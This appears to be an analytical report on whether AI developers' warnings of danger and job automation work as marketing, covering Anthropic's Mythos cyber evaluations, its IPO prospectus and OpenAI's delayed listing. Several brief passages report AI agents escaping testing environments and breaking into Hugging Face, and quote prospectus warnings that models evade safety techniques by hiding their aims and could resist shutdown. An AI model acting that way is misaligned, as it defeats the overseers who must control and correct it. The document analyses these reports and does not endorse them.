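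Sam Altman called restricted releases of this kind "fear-based marketing", according to Ars Technica, as cited in Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. Altman competes with Anthropic, and he ran OpenAI for most of the staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI also shelved a model on safety grounds a few months after Mythos. This suggests that he thinks a developer can have honest reasons to hold a model back, though he could still be right about Mythos.

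Some people in the security business were also sceptical. In *Mythos or mirage*, written for the security consultancy Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) urged designers of security systems to look past the marketing to the operational burdens the model would bring. Jowers criticised the product for promising defenders too much help, but did not claim that the danger was invented. The experts whom Platformer described as rattled took the warning seriously.

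### Tests by a government institute

OpenAI's critics in 2019 had little evidence to work with, but people who doubted Anthropic could soon read an independent test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested AI models' cybersecurity abilities since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's first results for that model.

One part of the evaluation used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test separate skills, but a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human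 expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos did not complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the exercise, so AISI could conclude little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI also warned that its simulations were easier than many real targets, because they had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

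Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, took that uncertainty as a reason to withhold judgement on a "much-hyped" model. This is fair for the strongest version of the threat. However, a test without defenders can't show that a model would fail against them, and many real organisations have weak defences.

Later tests made Mythos look stronger. Mythos completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the confusion to there being two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one from April. The Glasswing partners received the April version. People who said Mythos was barely better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often right about the early version.

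GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI judged the two models to be at a similar level when it first tested GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to separate six successes from three, since two equally good models would often differ by that much (a Fisher exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.37). The April version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it was ahead.

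The AI Security Institute (AISI) thought Mythos's abilities probably came from general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding, not from "a breakthrough specific to one model". Critics can use this against Anthropic, because a company that warns about its own model seems to be claiming that it is special. But Anthropic had said from the start that others would soon catch up, and the rapid arrival of GPT-5.5 supports that part of the warning. So does the wider trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of cyber task models could complete was doubling every 8 months on its November 2025 estimate and every 4.7 months on its February 2026 estimate. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

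Mythos therefore matched its maker's claims much more closely than GPT-2 did. That makes it harder to dismiss the warning as empty advertising. It is also harder to tell whether the warning helped sell the model, because a bank that read AISI's results had a reason to want it however Anthropic described it.

In 2026 companies confirmed several incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation and affected outside organisations. OpenAI's agents were responsible for the best-known case, at Hugging Face, but Engadget's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot also got out of their testing environments. After that, investors could learn about the danger from the news as well as from company statements. This makes any effect of the autumn's warnings harder to isolate, because the incidents could also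 have moved share prices in September.

The incidents did not clearly drive away business customers either. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that its revenue from companies grew 32 percent from June to July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, while its overall annualised revenue grew 20 percent (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). But large firms take months to choose software, so most of those customers had probably decided before they heard about the break-in.

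### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In it, the company warned prospective shareholders that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them, weaponized them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors in its own prospectus. That is about 28 percent of Anthropic's prospectus and at most 15 percent of SpaceX's.

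Many of the disclosures are remarkable for a sales document. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic acknowledged fears of catastrophe "within our organization". The company admitted that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that this might make it less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It doubted that the entire insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI accident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that models could "resist shutdown".

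American securities law gives a company strong reasons to publish such text whether or not it helps to sell shares. The text may therefore not be meant as a sales pitch, even if some investors infer that a technology that frightens insurers must be powerful.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires a company to describe the important factors that make its shares risky. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstates an important fact or misleads them by omitting one. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Courts also tend to protect a company from liability for optimistic forecasts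 if specific warnings accompany them.

Leaving out a risk can therefore cost a company far more than including it. Anthropic was about to raise $81 billion. If an AI accident halved the share price and buyers could show that the company had hidden the danger, they might claim up to about $40 billion. Even if Anthropic's lawyers put the chance of that at only one in 10,000, the expected cost would be $4 million, far more than the cost of writing a paragraph. Because extinction would leave nobody to sue, the warning is useful mainly against lawsuits over smaller AI disasters.

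Anthropic also had little choice by October, because Hubinger had already made his estimate of the chance of extinction public. If the prospectus had not mentioned the possibility, a future plaintiff could have used the omission as evidence against the company. A company would have published something like this passage whether it loved talking about doom or found such talk embarrassing, so the passage is very weak evidence of Anthropic's attitude.

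The State of AI, an online publication, argued in September that the filing would be a real test, because Anthropic had risked little by talking about existential risk until its officers and directors had to sign a document with legal consequences. The signatures do make the statements more credible, but a company faces much greater legal danger if it understates a risk than if it overstates one. The filing strongly suggests that Anthropic's lawyers considered the risk worth disclosing, but it is weak evidence of how large the directors think the risk is.

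The length of the risk section is no better a guide. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Many of Anthropic's 93 pages cover ordinary matters such as losing key staff or failing to get enough computing power. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote all those words for shareholders and said little about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public. The current lack of one fits the legal explanation, because the law makes a company answer to the people who buy its shares.

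The founders' letter in the same filing is more useful evidence, because the law doesn't require one. In it they wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. They chose to mention danger to potential investors, and used it to explain why the company should exist, as Anthropic also does when it courts business customers. But the letter promotes the founders' own carefulness. A company may gain by warning of a danger it offers to protect against, but it doesn't follow that it would gain by saying its own product might harm the customer.

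### The political price

Anthropic told investors that its public statements might cost them money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's warning that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company listed investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas as possible consequences. It also said it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue.

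The passage shows that Anthropic thought the warnings might hurt its business, but it doesn't disprove the theory that they are profitable overall. A section on risk factors covers only what could go wrong. If the same statements had also won Anthropic hundreds of large customers, its lawyers would not have said so there.

Some of the harm had already happened. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Government agencies provided less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, but the company feared that the dispute would put off private customers too. In June, the Department of Commerce put worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To make sure it complied,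 Anthropic switched off both models for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions.

The warnings can't be blamed for all of this. The dispute with the Pentagon began because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and a company could take that position without ever mentioning extinction. The export restrictions are more likely to be connected to the warnings. When a company says publicly that a family of models threatens national security, officials may well believe it, although the Commerce Department could have reached the same view from its own assessment. Either way, Anthropic temporarily lost the use of two products because a government thought they were dangerous, which no company would want from its advertising.

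### The listing

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, but on 18 November it set the price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened the next morning at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

These figures show that talk of extinction does not make a company impossible to sell. Buyers had been through months of alarm and a 93-page list of dangers, and they still paid more than Anthropic had first asked. But we can't tell whether the warnings helped without knowing what buyers would have paid for the same company had it not issued them.

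Anthropic's revenue is one reason to expect a high price anyway. Its third-quarter revenue was 47 percent higher than its second-quarter revenue, and its net loss had narrowed, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom*. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in late May, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported. If we subtract the $81 billion of new money from November's $1.5 trillion valuation, the company was worth about $1.42 trillion, also about 47 percent more than in May. The match is partly luck, because the $1.5 trillion is a rounded number. Still, revenue probably grew by more than 47 percent in the nearly six months between the two valuations, so investors in November were probably paying no more for each dollar of revenue than they had in May. This comparison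 gives no sign that September's alarm made Anthropic more attractive to investors.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in value for the first time in May, seven weeks after it announced Mythos, a model it said was too dangerous to release. A critic could argue that this earlier warning was the important one. The timing is equally consistent with investors being impressed by the warning, the tests or the sales figures. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead largely to its early decision to concentrate on business customers.

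Scarcity also raised the price. Anthropic was the first frontier developer whose shares the public could buy without also investing in a larger business such as Google's. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, told reporters that some buyers may simply not have wanted to miss a rare opportunity. Index funds, which buy whatever the stock index contains, had to buy shares regardless of what the prospectus suggested about the power of AI. The analytics firm Intropic expected them to buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

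Some of the demand came from companies that do business with Anthropic. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion on computing in the coming years. Several of these companies make the chips or run the data centres it will pay for, so they had good reason to want Anthropic to have plenty of cash.

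The first-day jump is even less informative than the price. It measures how much more the market valued the shares than the banks had, and the gain went to the people who got shares at $83. Anthropic would have raised about $13.9 billion more if it had sold all 980 million shares at the closing price. The 17 percent gain was also close to the average for American IPOs since 1980, which is a little under 20 percent. Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13 percent by the close, though no new information about extinction risk came out that day.

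### OpenAI stays private

In September, Big Technology predicted that the warnings could hurt the prospects of both companies' listings. That prediction looks clearly wrong for Anthropic, whose sale set a record, although the sale might have gone even better in a calmer autumn. For OpenAI, the prediction seems at first to have come true.

On 11 September Altman told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and that OpenAI would not list in 2026. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) reported that by the end of the month he had said OpenAI would not hurry to list until it could make "confident safety decisions". He explained in the interview that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. That may be harder for a company with public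 shareholders.

But OpenAI had been moving towards a later date before the September alarm. It filed its paperwork confidentially in June and said a listing might take a while. Later that month, the *New York Times* reported that the company was leaning towards 2027, mainly because SpaceX's shares had jumped after its own listing and then fallen quickly, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). Markets were also nervous about the war with Iran. In August, Friar told employees that OpenAI would go public in 2027, though perhaps earlier if business went very well. She also said the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

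So safety may have been the deciding reason for delaying the IPO, but it wasn't what first led the company to consider a delay. A chief executive who has already decided to wait for a better market loses nothing by saying he is waiting for the sake of humanity, and it sounds much better. Marketplace noted that Oura was also putting off its IPO, and Oura makes health-tracking rings, which raise no fears of AI takeover.

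The delay complicates both sides' arguments. If Altman really postponed the listing because of safety, fear of AI kept OpenAI out of the market where it could have raised the most money, at a time when it badly needed money (it lost $39 billion in 2025). If he postponed it for financial reasons, he used safety as a respectable excuse. OpenAI would then still benefit from fear, but not in the way critics usually allege. They say fear helps a company sell, whereas here it would protect the company's reputation while it put off selling.

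### Separating the warning from the product

Economists have a standard method, the event study, for measuring how a piece of news affects a share price. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then look at how far the shares depart from that pattern when the news comes out. If *R* is the return on the shares that day and *M* is the return on the whole market, the abnormal return is

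*A* = *R* − (*α* + *βM*),

where *α* is the company's usual daily return when the market is flat and *β* is how strongly its shares usually respond to the market. The researcher estimates both from earlier trading days.

The abnormal return on the day of an announcement like the one for Mythos would combine the effect of the warning with that of learning that a powerful new model exists. A study could better separate these effects by comparing three kinds of event: model launches with a warning, launches of similarly capable models without one, and warnings with no product attached. The May 2023 statement and Coxon's resignation are examples of the last kind. The announcement of 30 November 2026 would be a poor choice because Amodei told investors at the same time that the next model would be delayed.

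Anthropic's shares have traded only since November, so a researcher would have to study earlier warnings through companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose prices also depend on many other things. Even with years of trading, small effects would be hard to detect. If the shares move by about 4 percent on a normal day for reasons unrelated to warnings, the average over *n* warnings has a standard error of about 4/√*n* percentage points. After 64 separate warnings, the researcher could measure the average effect only to within about one percentage point either way, which for Anthropic is around $15 billion.

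For customers, an experiment would work better. A researcher could recruit several hundred people who choose software for large companies and show each of them an announcement of the same fictional model. Half the announcements would include a warning that the model is dangerous. Half of those with the warning, and half of those without it, would also include test results from an outside body. The table uses invented numbers to show what share of buyers might order a trial in each case.

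| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No test results | 30% | 38% |
| Outside test results | 50% | 46% |

In this example, the warning attracts buyers who have nothing else to judge by and puts off some of those who have seen the test results. Orders rise from 30 percent with no information to 46 percent with both the warning and the results. The results account for the entire increase, and the warning reduces it, but someone who compared only those two figures might credit the warning. GPT-2 was in the top row for most of 2019, while Mythos moved to the bottom row as soon as AISI published its results. If real buyers behaved like these, a warning would have been a better sales pitch for GPT-2 than for Mythos, but OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2019.

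The researcher should also vary the kind of warning, because buyers could respond in opposite ways to a warning about criminals and a warning about loss of control. Participants should include the lawyers and security staff who can block a purchase. The researcher should offer every participant a real trial, so that wrong answers have consequences for them.

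## Are predictions of full automation a sales pitch?

Critics who call extinction claims advertising have to explain why a threat to the customer would help sell the product. Full-automation claims don't raise this problem, because the person who loses the job isn't the person who buys the software. An employer who hears that AI will replace half of all junior office workers hears that it will save money. The statement "This system can do an accountant's work" is a warning to accountants, but it also describes a product their employer could buy.

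The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, passes over this difference. He calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling", whether they concern the economy or the species, and compares them to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames. But a burning truck hurts the driver who bought it, whereas automation puts the buyer's workers out of a job. Newport also argues that a company that believes its warnings must stop work at once, and that one that doesn't is exploiting people's anxiety. That is a hard choice for someone who expects extinction, but someone who expects mass unemployment can honestly think that society should build the technology anyway and share the proceeds.

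### What the companies predicted, and by when

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast on 28 May 2025. According to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which summarized an interview with him in its own words, he said AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in one to five years. He repeated the jobs forecast in January 2026 and again gave one to five years, which made the deadline about eight months later.

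Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who by then headed Microsoft AI, went further in the *Financial Times* on 11 February 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the work that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do at a computer.

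Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI researcher, which would do the kind of work its own staff do, by March 2028. OpenAI repeated the target in *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Speaker | Date | What AI does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | Could remove half of entry-level office jobs | 2026 to 2030 |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Will fully automate most professional tasks done at a computer | February to August 2027 |
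| OpenAI | October 2025 | Should work as an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |

Because Amodei said "could", his forecast will be hard to refute even in 2030. Suleyman's is much easier to check, but he was talking about tasks, and many people thought he meant jobs. When he explained the distinction on a podcast in June, four months later, Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* treated it as a retraction. His original sentence does say "tasks", so he had less to retract than the headline suggests. Microsoft was still promoting the idea of AI as staff at the time. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had just suggested treating AI agents like human employees.

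### The forecasts soften

In 2023 Sam Altman said that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", as Garicano recalls in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*. In May 2026 Altman told a conference in Australia that he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, Newport reports. Amodei changed his emphasis the same month. He now argued that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill the worker's day and makes the worker ten times as productive, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*.

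This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper that total spending on it rises. Whether it saves jobs depends on how much demand grows. If each worker produces ten times as much, employers need the same number of workers only if customers want ten times as much work. If customers want three times as much, employers need 30 percent of the workers. The reassuring and alarming forecasts are therefore based on the same claim about the product and differ only in expected demand, so a company can switch from one to the other without weakening its sales pitch.

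Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers* attributes the change to the approaching share sales, because investors would rather hear about a productivity tool than an employment catastrophe. It also mentions public hostility to AI and the slow pace of job losses, which are at least as plausible explanations. The share-sale theory conflicts with some critics' view that job-loss forecasts attract investors. If executives are accused of trying to raise money whether or not they predict mass unemployment, nothing they say could count as evidence against the accusation.

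The softening didn't last, either. Lichtenberg reports that in June Amodei said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. By September Anthropic had outlined three levels of disruption to American jobs. The headline figure in Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) was a loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years. A set of scenarios shows the company's uncertainty better than a single number does, but it is also harder to prove wrong.

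### What the wage bill is worth to investors

Companies selling shares like to describe how large their market could become. Software firms usually estimate this from the number of potential customers and what each might spend. In its prospectus, Anthropic instead used the value of knowledge workers' labor in 2025, which it put at more than $40 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. That is about a third of the $118 trillion that Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives for world output. Anthropic says that AI will make these workers more productive and "expand this value", and it doesn't forecast in the prospectus that it will earn anything like the full amount.

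A simple calculation shows how much a valuation depends on the share of this work that AI takes over. Suppose that

*revenue* = *W* × *a* × *p* × *k*,

where *W* is the $40 trillion, *a* is the share of the work that AI does, *p* is what employers pay for AI as a fraction of what the work used to cost, and *k* is the developer's share of the market. Let employers pay a fifth of the old cost, let the developer win 30 percent of the market and keep a quarter of its revenue as profit, and let investors pay 25 times annual profit. All of these numbers except *W* are invented.

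| Share of work AI does | Developer's yearly revenue | Value of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $48 billion | $0.3 trillion |
| 10% | $240 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 50% | $1,200 billion | $7.5 trillion |

On these assumptions, an investor who expects AI to do a tenth of knowledge work would value the developer at about the valuation implied by Anthropic's November share sale. Revenue would still have to grow a great deal, since Anthropic's was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

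The expected date of automation matters nearly as much as the share. If investors discount the future at 10 percent a year, a company that will be worth $7.5 trillion in five years is worth about $4.7 trillion now. If it will take twenty years to reach that value, it is worth about $1.1 trillion now. An executive can therefore add more to the share price by persuading investors that automation is near than by persuading them only that it is coming. This gives executives a commercial reason to predict early dates, despite the risk of being proved wrong.

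But automation alone doesn't make a developer rich. If competition drives the price of AI from a fifth of the old cost to a twentieth, the developer in the bottom row is worth about $1.9 trillion instead of $7.5 trillion, even though AI still does half of all knowledge work. Employers and their customers then keep most of the gain. None of the three forecasts includes the price, which should matter to an investor at least as much as the number of jobs lost.

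In the 2025 interview, Amodei suggested that governments could take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he told Axios, which is true if sales stay the same. For the developer in the example, such a tax would take 12 percent of profits unless the developer could raise prices. But the loss would be offset if the forecast that came with the proposal persuaded investors that AI would do 11.4 percent of knowledge work instead of 10. The tax would cost Anthropic money only if a government adopted it, so proposing it may have cost the company nothing.

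### Employers and staff

Even an employer who doubts the forecast may buy AI software in case a rival uses it to cut its wage bill, lower its prices and take customers. Axios reported in 2025 that it had talked to scores of chief executives and that every one was trying to work out when AI could replace workers. Axios's own managers had to explain why AI couldn't do a job before they could hire someone for it. Axios doesn't say it chose the chief executives at random, and those who are working out when to automate may not go on to do it.

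Investors in other industries are also afraid of being too late. Angelo (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* that software shares fell sharply in early February 2026. The fall came after Anthropic and OpenAI launched business agents but before Suleyman's interview, so it is better evidence that investors are frightened by products than by predictions.

Workers who expect a machine to replace them may learn to use it, or may accept lower pay to keep their jobs a little longer. Their employer gains either way. But they may also refuse to help train their replacement. The forecast can also give people who already work at AI companies a reason to object. Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, said in one of the Palisade Research interviews that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become permanently unemployable", and he expected broadly superhuman AI around the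 end of 2027. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* notes that the interview appeared on 15 November, four days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Lin also wanted AI research to slow to about a quarter of its current pace, which would be unlikely in a sales pitch.

### Jobs, adoption and output so far

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published evidence against his chief executive's forecast. In July 2026, Lichtenberg reports, McCrory wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which stood at 4.2 percent in June, and that he didn't expect one within a year. Unemployment had not risen faster in occupations where people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks than in other occupations. He also hadn't found any occupation in the government's list in which Claude handles every task. If the job forecasts were a sales message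 agreed on across the company, Anthropic probably wouldn't have let its economist contradict it in public.

McCrory did find weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed jobs, which is where Amodei said the losses would begin. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers in less exposed ones. This doesn't mean that AI removed 19 percent of those jobs, because a graduate who gives up on programming and takes a job in a less exposed field lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second.

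Hiring can weaken without raising an occupation's unemployment rate, because official statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never gets a first job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or lawyer. McCrory's comparison could therefore leave out some of the harm that Amodei predicted. But unemployment of 10 percent would be hard to miss, because it would mean roughly ten million more people out of work in the United States than in June.

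Firms are adopting AI more slowly than forecasts of full automation seem to require. In a Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) both draw on this survey question. At that rate, half of firms would use AI in early 2031. Adoption may well speed up, and the survey figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

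Businesses also report little effect on the size of their workforce. The Straits Times cites a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States and Europe, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in March 2026. Ninety percent of businesses reported that AI had not affected employment in the previous three years. Most of that period came before the AI agents of 2026, so the survey can't rule out a recent change.

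One would expect full automation to show up first in programming, but the gains there shrink between writing code and getting people to use the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Even if Suleyman is right about most tasks, employers could still need many of the people who do them.

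### Research led by Claude

The first customer for automated AI research is the developer itself, which can offer investors faster research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. When a company warns about this kind of automation, it is also describing what its shareholders are paying for.

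Anthropic publishes an index of how far it has automated its own AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" less than 1 percent of this work in February and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models for the ratings. This is a conflict of interest, since a higher number makes the company look both more advanced and more candid about the danger.

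The increase is harder to attribute to bias in the rating model. If the model had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, the February figure would have been at least 10 percent, but it was below 1 percent. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a constant bias in Claude's favor can't explain the rise. A change in the rating model could, and so could a change in the records it reads, for example if Claude now writes more of them and describes its own part prominently. An outside body could test this by having people rate a sample of the same projects without knowing the model's ratings.

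Outside evidence supports the direction of the claim more than its use of the word "led". METR, as described earlier, found that AI had substantially sped up Anthropic's research, mostly by assisting people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results.

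OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met its goals. In September it said that it had reached an earlier one, an "automated research intern" that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help can still be useful, but OpenAI could use a similarly generous standard to declare that it has met its March 2028 target.

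### Layoffs blamed on AI

"AI washing" first meant exaggerating AI's role in a product. By 2026 people also used it to describe employers blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Employers have good reason to do this, because shareholders would rather hear that software has replaced 500 people than that the company hired too many or is losing sales. Altman complained about the practice at a conference in early 2026, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper cites the payments company Block as a firm that used excitement about AI to justify cuts.

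His complaint is mildly against his own interest. When employers attribute layoffs to AI, they give companies like OpenAI free publicity and make those companies' forecasts seem to be coming true. Such claims also make people angry with the companies, so he may have thought the publicity did more harm than good.

The employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 AI-related job cuts in the US in 2025, Angelo reports. Employers announced about 1.2 million cuts in total that year, so AI accounted for under 5 percent. Because the count relies heavily on the reasons employers give, it includes cuts they wrongly blamed on AI and omits AI-related cuts for which they preferred not to mention it. Microsoft, for example, laid off 15,000 workers in 2025 without citing AI. The count also misses jobs that companies decided not to fill, which is where the studies of young workers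 suggest AI is having an effect.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the total is AI washing. A researcher could check whether the firms that blamed AI had installed it in the departments they cut, and whether they hired people for the same work within a year or two. Even if all 55,000 claims were true, they would be far too few to support Amodei's forecast.

### OpenAI's plan for the disruption it forecasts

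On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing policies for a world with superintelligence, including the robot taxes and public wealth fund mentioned earlier. According to CFO Dive, OpenAI warned that AI could erode the tax base that pays for Social Security and Medicaid, and suggested higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses.

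OpenAI may sincerely expect serious disruption and think governments are unprepared. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* found OpenAI's paper more visionary than anything public bodies had produced, but warned that companies act in their own interest. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that OpenAI was right that governments are behind, although no party has a bigger interest in the outcome than OpenAI. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, agreed with much of the paper but had already heard it all in the Senate's AI meetings of 2023 and 2024.

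Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, argues that OpenAI discusses a future of abundance as a way to avoid questions about the products it sells now. He also says that some of the company's proposals would bring it business. OpenAI asks governments to treat access to AI like access to electricity, subsidise it, and speed up the building of power supplies for data centres. OpenAI's proposed wealth fund would invest in AI companies on behalf of every citizen. He thinks this would make social programmes depend on the industry's success and give voters a financial reason to oppose anything that lowered AI companies' profits.

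The timing of the costs and benefits supports Salvaggio's reading more than the list of proposals does. OpenAI would pay little in taxes on AI profits as long as it is making heavy losses, while subsidies for access and electricity would help it immediately. But a sincere company might also want both, since people can't share in a technology they can't use. The proposals alone therefore don't show which reading is right.

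Spending by OpenAI and its executives is better evidence. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment suspected that the paper was cover for "regulatory nihilism". According to Goldman, he wrote on X that a better version would put the industry's political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda. In April, when the paper came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political group campaigning against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who called the paper a real improvement on earlier ones, said Leading the Future was attacking politicians for policies that OpenAI now endorsed.

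## Do extinction warnings distract the public from present harms?

Salvaggio complained that talk of a grand future lets OpenAI avoid questions about the products it sells now. Many critics say the same about talk of a terrible future. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some scholars made this point before ChatGPT came out. One interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said books like Bostrom's tell wonderful stories, which makes their subject easy to talk about but doesn't mean "that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

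Some executives at AI companies also argue that extinction warnings distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. Both wanted people to concentrate on current problems, a position that could be as self-interested as any extinction claim.

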